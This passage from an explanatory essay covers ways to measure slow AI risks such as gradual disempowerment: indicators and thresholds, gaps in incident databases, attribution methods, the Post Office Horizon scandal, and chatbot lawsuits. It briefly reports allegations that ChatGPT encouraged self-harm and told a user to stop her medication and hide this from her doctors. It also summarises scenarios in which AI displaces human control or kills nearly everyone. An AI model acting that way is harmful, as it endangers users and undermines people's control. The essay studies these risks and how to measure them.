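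People can also keep political influence after employers stop needing them. Governments in most rich countries pay retired people's pensions and seek their votes. This counts against any simple version of the idea that institutions look after only those whose work they depend on. A defender could reply that workers insist on good pensions because they expect to retire, so pensioners benefit from other people's bargaining power. Better evidence would come from following places where employers had stopped needing most adults under 60, and seeing whether people there could still get hospitals built and unpopular laws repealed.

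The last kind of evidence is whether people can still do particular things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes starting from what people want to keep doing, without requiring that they control the AI itself. "Influence over the state" is too vague for anyone to say when it has been lost. It is much easier to check whether a refused applicant can still get a person to reread her file within a month, or whether a town can still stop a hospital from closing. If people could still do nearly everything on such a list after AI had taken over most office work, the warning would have been wrong, or at least far too early.

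People who would rather wait should make predictions too. Davidson expects that once a slow loss of influence begins, people will understand it better and respond more effectively than they could today. If several years of clear evidence that human checks were weakening led to many reports but no change in how offices used their software, that would count against his prediction.

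## Measuring slow change before it becomes an incident

A prediction about a slow risk can be tested only if someone collects the relevant figures. In ten years, nobody at the benefits office will know how many files the staff read this year unless someone writes the number down now. Researchers have several ideas about what to record and how to present it, and each can mislead if used carelessly.

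### Indicators and thresholds

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to detect slow change. A threshold is a value of the indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due. Consider the benefits office where the share of files that staff read fell by five points a year. Suppose it had made a rule at the start to hire more clerks if the share ever fell below 70 per cent. The rule would have applied after seven years, when the share reached 65 per cent, whatever the clerks then considered normal.

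Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. In the economy, they would track AI's share of output and of major corporate decisions, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure the share of the most popular content that people make, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

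Some of these would be hard to count. National accounts divide income between workers and owners, and whatever an AI system earns goes to its owner. To measure AI's share separately, statisticians would have to decide how much of an insurer's profit came from its software and how much from its brand, buildings and staff.

Organisations can also game an indicator. Suppose an insurer's AI places £10 million of orders a year, and a regulator limits unsupervised AI spending to £1 million. The insurer can comply by paying a clerk to approve several hundred orders an hour. Recorded unsupervised spending falls to zero, but the AI still chooses what to buy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to hit a target for it. Planting errors in the orders to see whether the clerk catches them is harder to game, as long as the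 clerk can't tell which orders are tests.

An indicator can also move for harmless reasons. If the benefits office starts renewing unchanged claims automatically, staff will read a smaller share of files even if they check the difficult ones as carefully as before. A law may be complicated because software drafted it or because its subject, such as pensions, is complicated.

Chance causes false alarms too. Suppose staff really read 75 per cent of files, and each month an auditor estimates that share from a random sample of 100. If the alarm threshold were 70 per cent, the sample would fall below it by chance in about one month in ten, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 70 per cent. Requiring two low months in a row would cut that to about 10 per cent, but the office would take at least a month longer to respond to a real decline.

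Even official figures change after publication. If a government had promised to act when American workers' share of business income fell below 53 per cent, it might have acted on the first figure for the second quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics seems to have revised since.

It is also unclear where most thresholds should go. Kulveit and colleagues leave open when the loss of influence becomes critical and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills as they rely on AI. In the model, skills collapse once AI passes a critical level of performance. The paper suggests warning signs from research on other complex systems, which often recover more slowly from disturbances and vary more widely before a sudden change. A manager who tested staff regularly might therefore worry if their scores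 became erratic or took longer to recover after a bad month.

The paper acknowledges that existing evidence supports its estimates of how fast skills fade but not the existence of a critical level. If skills decline steadily instead, the warning signs may never appear. The paper also estimates that, in one setting of its model, doing a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve 92 per cent more capability than taking no action. An office could switch the AI software off one day a week and test staff before and after to see whether the estimate is roughly right.

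Even a precise threshold can be hard to connect to an indicator. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes a threshold that AI agents would cross if they could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Its suggested indicators of automated AI research include how much code agents write on their own, whether they can do work that takes researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. A company could see all of these rise for years without knowing how close it was to the threshold.

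*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against treating indicators as "trip wires" that trigger a response when they cross a threshold, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. It recommends using indicators to structure regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary. This is sensible for measures of what AI can do, where a milestone may turn out to matter less than people expected. But officials who haven't committed to a response in advance can explain away each new reading, especially when it differs from the last by only a point or two.

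One compromise is to fix the threshold in advance but promise only a review if it is crossed. If the share of files that staff read fell below 70 per cent, the office would have to publish an explanation within a month and pay an outsider to test its checks. A false alarm would then do little harm, and the manager could not quietly decide that 65 per cent was acceptable.

Other researchers have tried to measure human influence itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but concedes that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do offer a unit. They measure a person's power by how many goals she could achieve and how reliably, whatever she happens to want. Ignoring delays, and with the setting they prefer, the formula is:

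power = log₂ (sum of the squared chances of achieving each goal)

Suppose a refused applicant has eight possible remedies, such as having her file reread or speaking to a manager. If all eight are certain to work, her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If only four remain, it is 2 bits. If all eight remain but each works only half the time, it is log₂ (8 × 0.25), or 1 bit. An office that kept every remedy on paper but made each work only half the time would therefore score worse than one that openly abolished half of them.

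The formula for a group gives more weight to people with less power. With its inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits of power each have a combined score of 2, while two people with 5 bits and 1 bit have a combined score of about 0.9. The measure could reveal the rise of a small elite, which Davidson thinks is more likely than everyone losing power. But Heitzig and Potham designed it as a goal for AI systems to pursue, and their paper is purely theoretical. To use it on a real town, someone would have to list what people might want and estimate their chances of getting it, and two honest researchers could produce very different lists.

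Rival countries would also need to trust each other's figures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts gradual disempowerment among the risks of military AI and compares the problem with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors would have no comparable way to find out how many decisions an army had handed to AI.

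### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI. Contributors submit articles, and editors decide what qualifies. An entry must describe an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, but the editors do not judge whether the allegation is true. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that report the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

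The OECD's definition could in principle include a slow harm, because it covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event. In practice, the benefits office's ten years of unread files would be hard to capture in the OECD's monitor, because they would have to lead to a cluster of articles in a single week. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it may record articles about the same event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart.

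Other definitions rule out slow harm more directly. The definition used by AIAAIC, another public database, requires a "sudden" event that becomes public (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). Staff of the AI Incident Database examined why so many submissions failed to qualify and described their own definition as "eventy" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022).

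Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass before it enters a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Modest differences at each stage compound into very large ones. Suppose 1,000 sudden harms each have a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, and 1,000 slow harms each have a 50 per cent chance. About 530 of the sudden harms would enter the database (1,000 × 0.9⁶) but only about 16 of the slow ones (1,000 × 0.5⁶).

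Researchers who use the databases acknowledge this gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone can report, so the databases probably undercount them. The incidents also came from journalists, lawyers, regulators and companies, and none included a child's own account. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that a copyright case today could be an early sign that artists' work is losing its value. The researchers didn't code incidents that way because it would have been speculation. That was reasonable for a study of incidents, but a reader could go through every case without seeing the trend that some of them might belong to.

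*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes counting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. At the benefits office, a near miss might be a wrong refusal that a clerk noticed before the letter went out. Such reports could reveal a problem before it harmed many people, but they depend on clerks still noticing errors. As with overrides, a fall in the number of reports could mean that the software had improved or that the staff had stopped looking.

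Both databases also have a category for harm that has not happened yet. The AI Incident Database calls it an "issue", and the OECD calls it a "hazard", which is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. By 2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. A newspaper article warning about unread files could count as a hazard even if nobody had identified a victim. But the number of hazards depends on how much journalists write about a danger, and they may stop once it becomes familiar. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined, though a declining share doesn't show that the harm declined.

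Laws that require companies to report incidents will not soon fill the gap in public data on slow change. Mengesha and colleagues explain that authorities in the European Union don't have to publish the reports they receive. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply only to a few leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

A rising count is also ambiguous, because it could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these by estimating total harm and total use for two periods and comparing how fast each grew. In one example, they look at Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

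| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Harmful share | about 60% | about 33% |
| Separate cases found in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

Use tripled while the number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, an increase of 1.6 million. The average conversation became safer even though total harm rose, so seeing both changes requires tracking both the number of harmful conversations and their share of the total.

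Mengesha and colleagues call their confidence in this result "medium", which may be too high. Their estimates apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot. OpenAI had rated its models' responses in conversations it considered challenging, so the harmful share in ordinary ones may be much lower. The method also relies on events that can be counted, so it could miss a person who comes to depend on a chatbot over six months and 200 conversations that each look harmless.

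The same example shows how a single article can distort a database. Their search of the AI Incident Database found two cases of the harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

For harms that are too private or widespread to report one by one, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems, similar to the ratings that Sharma and colleagues made of conversations with Claude. If experts' estimates of a harm differ by a factor of more than 100, the method gives no estimate. This is better than reporting zero, which a minister could easily mistake for evidence of no harm.

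### When a yes-or-no chart helps

People may overlook a slow change even when someone has measured it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell, Griffiths and Dubey, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports experiments on whether a different chart would help. The figures here are from an earlier manuscript, *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, which cites a Florida survey in which many people could not detect a rise in temperature over five years. Their politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the actual temperature did.

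In the main experiment, 799 Americans read about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a chart showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers made the charts in pairs with equally strong trends. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 among those who saw the lake chart and 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Those who saw the lake chart also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

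The difference remained when the temperature graph included a trend line, so it was not only because people had failed to spot the rise. The difference also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

Liu and colleagues think the lake chart works partly by creating an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, 73 per cent of people who saw it thought the pattern had changed suddenly, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature chart. The researchers had generated both charts with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a sudden change rated the effect of climate change about one point higher.

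They also built a statistical model to estimate the year in which a sudden change most likely happened. Its estimates, too, were more confident for the lake data than for the temperature data. A slightly warm winter is within normal temperature variation, but several winters in a row without ice look as if conditions have changed. Because the model allowed only for sudden change, its results show where someone who expects a jump is likely to see one.

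Dubey told Grist, an environmental news site, "We are not hoodwinking people", because both charts represent the same warming. He is right that neither chart contains a false figure. But people who saw the lake chart were more likely to form a false belief about when and how the change happened, which could matter if they then looked for a cause. If a manager saw a chart that made checking at the benefits office seem to collapse in the eighth year, she might blame whoever took charge that year and leave the caseload unchanged.

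A yes-or-no chart is easiest to defend when the thing it measures has two states. Ice either holds a skater or it doesn't, and skaters care more about that than about half a degree of temperature. Many social changes have no natural dividing line, so whoever makes the chart has to choose one. For example, the benefits office could publish an annual answer to the question "Could the staff handle every application if we switched the software off?" With 10,000 applications a month and 100 decisions per clerk, the answer is yes with 100 clerks and no with 99, although 99 clerks would fall behind by only 100 applications a month. The chart would exaggerate the loss of that one clerk, then show no change as the number fell from 99 to 25.

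It would be more useful to ask, for example, whether the staff could keep up for six months without anyone waiting more than an extra month, because that allows for small shortfalls the office can manage. The office should choose the question before it sees the data, and print the number of clerks beside the answer. Otherwise a campaigner could try several cut-offs and publish the one that made the change look most abrupt, and a manager could publish one the office had not yet crossed.

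It is also unclear how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what people do. In a study that took about two minutes, participants looked at a chart once and gave ratings. Someone who saw "no" every year for a decade might get used to it, as the clerks got used to unread files.

### How much of a harm AI caused

Even a clear trend does not show that AI caused it. Climate scientists have a similar problem with heatwaves, which also happened before people began to warm the planet. They can't say that warming caused a particular heatwave the way a spark causes a fire, but they can estimate how much more likely warming made it.

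They start by defining the event, for instance a week at least as hot as the one that just occurred in the same region. They then estimate its yearly probability in today's climate (p₁) and in a climate without the warming that people have caused (p₀). Weather records help with both, but the second climate no longer exists, so scientists also simulate it with climate models that leave out the extra greenhouse gases. The two probabilities give two results:

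probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1 / probability ratio

Suppose a model simulates 1,000 summers in each climate, and a week this hot occurs in 50 of the summers with warming and 10 of those without it. Then p₁ is 0.05 and p₀ is 0.01, so the probability ratio is 5 and the attributable fraction is 0.8. In a century of today's climate we would expect five such summers, and four of them would not have happened without the warming, though nobody can say which four.

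The 80 per cent estimate is imprecise. Chance alone could easily have produced anywhere from 5 to 18 hot summers in the simulations without warming. Even if the figure of 50 were exact, the ratio could be anything from about 3 to 10, and the attributable fraction from about 64 to 90 per cent. The climate model may also be wrong in ways that more simulations wouldn't reveal. An attributable fraction of 80 per cent does not mean that warming supplied 80 per cent of the heat, though people often read it that way. The same week might have been only a degree or two cooler without warming.

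Wrong refusals at the benefits office rose from 2 to 3 per cent of valid applications, which gives a probability ratio of 1.5 and an attributable fraction of a third. If the rate had instead fallen to 1 per cent, the ratio would be 0.5, and the new way of working would have prevented one wrong refusal for every one that remained.

But the 2 per cent comes from the past, and the office's caseload and budget have changed since then. An AI version of the method would need an estimate of how many wrong refusals the office would make today without AI. Climate scientists can remove greenhouse gases from a model because they understand atmospheric physics well enough to simulate it, but nobody has a model of society that can simulate the past ten years without AI.

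To measure the effect of a single use of AI, a government with 40 benefits offices, for example, could choose 20 at random to receive the software and give it to the others three years later. The random choice should roughly even out differences in budgets and caseloads between the groups. Auditors would reread a sample of decisions from every office, and the difference in wrong refusals between the groups would estimate the effect of the software and the habits it encouraged. Researchers could also run the analysis on earlier years, when no office had the software, as Ibrahim and Zaki did with Reddit. If the analysis often found an effect in those years, they would know not to trust it.

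AI could still affect the comparison offices, which don't have the software. Applicants may use chatbots to write their claims, and new clerks may have relied on AI throughout their training. Suppose this had already raised wrong refusals in those offices from 2 to 2.5 per cent, while the offices with the software were at 3 per cent. The probability ratio would be 1.2 and the attributable fraction a sixth, half the true figure. The underestimate would grow as AI spread more widely.

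The largest slow risks may have no comparison group. The United States has one labour market, so nobody can randomly give AI to half of it and compare the workers' share of income in each half. Countries can be compared, but they differ in many other ways and trade with each other. Existing comparison groups can also disappear. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could estimate how Google's summaries affected Wikipedia partly because most German and French readers did not have them yet, and that works only until Google introduces the summaries for those readers too.

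Climate scientists can use temperature readings that people took long before anyone worried about warming. The nearest equivalent for AI would be records from offices, schools and newsrooms that have not yet adopted it, such as how often staff make mistakes, how long they spend on each case and how well they work without help. Researchers could still collect these in places that use little AI, but there will probably be fewer such places each year. Once a clerk has spent ten years approving AI drafts, researchers can't go back and test the skills she had before.

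## Using cases and scenarios without misleading people

Few people will ever look at a table of how many files a benefits office reads each year. Another way to draw attention to a slow risk is to give people a memorable case, which they otherwise lack. It could be a real scandal, one person's death or an invented story about the future. Each can also mislead people about the risk.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

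In 1999 the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, most of them run by independent postmasters. Faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing. Postmasters' contracts made them responsible for any shortfall, and the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted many of them for dishonesty. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024), a briefing for the House of Lords, gives the government's estimate of 983 convictions. Some of those convicted went to prison. Others blamed for shortfalls lost their homes, and several killed themselves.

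Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, was not AI, but people overlooked the harm it caused for reasons that would also apply to a slow AI risk. Each shortfall looked like the work of one dishonest postmaster, and the Post Office told those who complained that nobody else had the problem. Many postmasters pleaded guilty for fear of prison, often on their lawyers' advice. Court records therefore listed thefts that had never happened, and anyone counting them would have concluded that many postmasters were stealing and seen no sign of a software fault.

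| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The Post Office starts to install Horizon |
| 2004 | Alan Bates, a postmaster, contacts the magazine *Computer Weekly*, which can do little with one source |
| 2009 | *Computer Weekly* publishes the stories of seven postmasters |
| 2013 | Accountants hired by the Post Office report faults in Horizon |
| December 2019 | The High Court rules that Horizon had bugs and errors |
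| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal overturns 39 convictions |
| 14 December 2023 | An official advisory board asks the government to overturn all the convictions |
| 1 January 2024 | ITV, a British television channel, starts to show the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* |
| 10 January 2024 | The prime minister promises a law to clear the postmasters |
| 24 May 2024 | The law takes effect |

More than 10 million people watched the Post Office drama in its first week, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. The trade magazine InPublishing pointed out that it contained no new information. In *Attention to Post Office Horizon IT scandal*, Tobitt (2024) counts about 350 stories in *Computer Weekly* alone since 2009, along with several BBC documentaries and a book. A petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive of an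 honour had about 4,000 signatures for much of its three years, but a week after the first episode it had a million.

Nick Wallis, the journalist who wrote the book, thinks many people had heard about the 2021 court ruling as one day's news without learning what the postmasters had been through. He was a consultant on the drama and admits he is biased, but his explanation fits the petition. A drama can also let viewers see in four evenings a change that took twenty years.

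The publicity also reached some of the victims. In *Post Office Convictions & Compensation*, a letter he wrote as the Post Office's chief executive, Read (2024) welcomed it because it could reach people who had not yet come forward. CA Magazine's *'It has to become harder to do the wrong thing'* reports that 50 new potential victims contacted lawyers.

It is harder to say how much the drama changed what the government did. The advisory board had written two weeks before the first episode, and by 19 December the responsible minister had already asked for legal advice on what more he could do. But the courts had overturned only 45 convictions by April 2021 and 103 by February 2024, or fewer than two a month in between. At that pace, the other 880 would have taken more than 40 years. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system*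 (2026), the government has since quashed 611 convictions under the new law. The drama probably kept ministers from postponing a plan they were already considering. This fits the research on disaster relief, in which coverage mattered most when officials could have decided either way.

Campaigners on slow AI risks could not expect a drama alone to have the effect that *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* had. By 2024 the postmasters had a court ruling, a public inquiry, an organised campaign and fifteen years of reporting behind them, so ministers could not dismiss the story as fiction. The postmasters had also known from the start that something was wrong, because each could see the shortfall on a screen. A person whose benefit claim fails because nobody opened her file gets an ordinary refusal letter, with no sign of the error.

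A harm can affect far more people than a famous scandal and still get little attention. In August 2024 a judge ruled that train companies had for years used the wrong court procedure to prosecute passengers over fares. LBC's *Almost £5m paid out to miscarriage of justice victims* reports that 48,222 people had their convictions quashed, about 49 times as many as the Horizon convictions, without any television drama. Most of the difference in attention is reasonable, since the average passenger lost £319 and some postmasters went to prison. But thousands of passengers may still not know they were wronged. The government wrote to everyone whose conviction was quashed, but only 10,339 of the 23,510 who had paid a fine had replied to collect their money.

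### Lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits have attached named victims to the vaguer worry that users are coming to depend on chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued the company. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product. Online searches for AI regulation rose after stories like this one.

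More lawsuits have followed. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such cases, announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a case in which the parents of a 31-year-old woman allege that ChatGPT advised her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and hide this from her doctors. OpenAI replied that she had used an older version and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations.

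Some of the harm in these cases developed slowly. Lawyers for some of the plaintiffs said their clients had first used ChatGPT for help with things like schoolwork and recipes. But courts require a serious injury, and someone who no longer trusts her own judgement after two years of asking a chatbot about every decision cannot sue over that. The lawsuits therefore come from the extreme end of a much larger group.

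A narrow set of cases tends to produce narrow remedies. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent the version of ChatGPT for teenagers more than 200 messages that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases it offered no help, not even a hotline number. OpenAI should fix that, and doing so could save lives. But a chatbot could pass this test every time while teenagers still depended on it for every small choice.

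The same lawsuit also shows how a case can point to the wider problem. In November 2026 the state of Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2 billion. Its complaint describes individual deaths, but also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on young people who say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. The state accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to hook its users, and its claims include public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community. If that claim succeeds, the law may address some slow harms that have no single victim. The claim is still only an allegation, and a judge could reject it.

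Using a disputed case to warn about a wider danger, such as dependence on AI, is risky. A man suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. If a campaign made his story its main example and he then lost in court, people might conclude that the worry about dependence was baseless too, although the verdict would have little to do with it.

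### Invented futures and the conjunction fallacy

A writer who has no suitable case can invent one. To explain gradual disempowerment, CBS News asks readers to imagine that they own Hammer Co., which makes hammers. A technology company starts to sell robots that make hammers faster than people do, along with AI agents that can run the office. The owner has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys the robots, customers choose the cheaper hammers, and the owner has to replace the staff or go out of business. CBS News then asks readers to imagine the same thing happening in every company.

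The story explains the mechanism well, because it has no villain and the owner acts against her own wishes. But it turns a slow risk into a sudden one by having everyone lose their job on the same day. In a real factory, the managers might keep most of the staff for years while the software made more and more of the decisions. The robots in the story also never make mistakes, and nobody in it belongs to a union or votes for a government that might intervene.

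Detail of this kind can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen, because whenever both happen, each one does. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who was concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

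Some psychologists reply that people take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer makes sense. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem and is closer to the hammer factory. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed over three times as likely, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

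The hammer story comes true only if at least five things happen. AI and robots must become able to do every job in the factory, and they must cost less than the staff. Customers must not care who made their hammers. No law or union agreement can stand in the way, and the same must then happen in most other industries. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A reader who finds every step believable may think that the whole story will probably happen.

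That 17 per cent is the chance of only one path. People could lose influence over the economy in other ways. For example, every company might keep its staff but let AI make the decisions. If there were two more paths as likely as the hammer story, and all three were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 42 per cent. Showing that one scenario is unlikely therefore doesn't show that the overall risk is small.

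Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic too. If a critic split the same story into ten steps instead of five and still gave each step 70 per cent, the total would fall below 3 per cent, although nothing about the future had changed. Each of the smaller steps should get about 84 per cent, which brings the total back to 17 per cent.

Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 has the same weakness as the hammer factory to a greater degree, because it needs several separate crises before the final cyberattack. Each detail helps readers picture the collapse but makes the story less likely to come true. The original paper on gradual disempowerment includes fewer details, so its claim is more likely to be true but harder to remember.

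But more detail does not always make a story more believable. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, won media attention for a while without moving the public, because people find exponential growth hard to grasp and the story feels unrealistic. They don't test this explanation. They have more evidence on documentaries, several of which made people care more about an issue. One of these, *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), was about climate change, so a film can draw attention to a slow risk without an invented plot.

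### Showing a case with its rate

The most obvious safeguard is to tell people how common a case is, but a warning that the case is unusual does not work well on its own. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people an article about a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. Some learned that her long stay was typical and others that it was far longer than average. Both groups then had a worse opinion of welfare recipients than people who had not read the article.

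Pictures of the rate seem to work better. A pictograph is a grid of small figures, for example 100 of them, with some coloured in to show how many people something affects. For *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions* (2005), Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel asked people to imagine having angina and choosing between surgery and a simpler procedure. Participants read the cure rates along with stories from patients. Stories that did not match the cure rates influenced their choices, but much less when a pictograph showed the rates. However, the choice was hypothetical and the cure rates were known, whereas few slow AI harms have a reliable rate to draw.

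Even a rough rate can change how readers see a case. Suppose a newspaper reported on a man who came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that spies were following him. It could print a grid of 10,000 conversations based on the rates from the study of Claude users. About 170 would be coloured for mild potential to distort beliefs, 40 for moderate and 8 for severe, and about 5 would show signs that a false belief had taken hold. Readers would see that cases like his were very rare and milder ones more common. The newspaper should add that the numbers came from one company's product and that the smallest are the least certain.

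Counts of people or conversations are also easier to reason about than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two-thirds gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only a quarter made this mistake.

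Counts can mislead if the totals differ. When trying to draw a red bean, many people would rather use a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 than one with 1 in 10, although a red bean is less likely in the larger bowl. A newspaper that uses grids of figures to compare two chatbots should therefore put the same number of figures in each grid.

The nearest equivalent to a rate for an invented scenario is a set of alternatives with probabilities. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman found that people who had explained why something might happen judged it less one-sidedly after also explaining a plausible alternative. *AI 2027* partly follows this approach by including two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and another in which developers slow down and people survive.

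Adding scenarios can backfire if nobody checks the probabilities. Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts imagined many possible futures for a country in detail, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100 per cent. Each story had become more believable, and none had become less so. A writer can prevent this by making the numbers add up and leaving room for futures that nobody has thought of. The hammer factory might come with four outcomes:

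- AI replaces nearly everyone, there and in most other industries (17 per cent).
- The factory keeps some staff, who have less and less say (30 per cent).
- The robots do the heavy work, while the staff work shorter hours and still run the firm (25 per cent).
- Something else happens (28 per cent).

These numbers are made up, and so would be most numbers a writer could offer today. Such numbers would still help, because a reader who disagreed could say which one was wrong and why.

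A writer should also state what a case does not show. Horizon is good evidence that an organisation can believe its software over hundreds of people for more than a decade, but not that this happens often with AI systems or that a slow harm will always end in a court ruling. The warning about the welfare article achieved little, so such a statement would probably work better next to a rate or a second case than by itself.

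### Whether safeguards weaken the message

A campaigner might object that people act on a story because it is simple and moving, and that adding grids and probabilities would weaken its effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found evidence for this in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), where they gave people a chance to donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read only statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, 40 per cent less than those who read only the girl's story.

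The drawback would matter less if the story and the figures reached people at different times. The Horizon drama moved viewers with the lives of a few postmasters, but officials already had the number of convictions. The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board argued from that number in its December 2023 letter, *Post Office Convictions* (2023). More than 900 postmasters had faced prosecution, and "there could not have been such a massive outbreak of criminality" among people who were generally honest. Quashing every conviction meant clearing some who were guilty, which members accepted as the lesser of two evils, according to the board's *Report of tenth meeting* (2024). They could judge this only because they had an idea of how many of the convicted were likely to be innocent.

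Figures can also make a case look worse. By September 2026 the government had compensated more than 14,000 people for losses connected with Horizon, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is about 14 times the number convicted. A viewer who learned this would see that the drama showed only the most visible part of the harm. Slow harms are often mild for each person and very common, so their rates may help campaigners more than the rates of dramatic harms do, although hunger is also common and statistics about it did not make people more generous.

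Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on stories about AI, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the story about the man and the spies alone, with a written warning that it is unusual, with a grid, or with a grid and a milder case. They would then ask how worried people were, how common they thought such cases were, and whether they would support a rule aimed at everyday dependence or only one aimed at delusions. If the grid made people's estimates more accurate without reducing support for the wider rule, campaigners would have no reason to leave it out. If support fell, they would have to decide how much support they were willing to gain from people's mistaken estimates.
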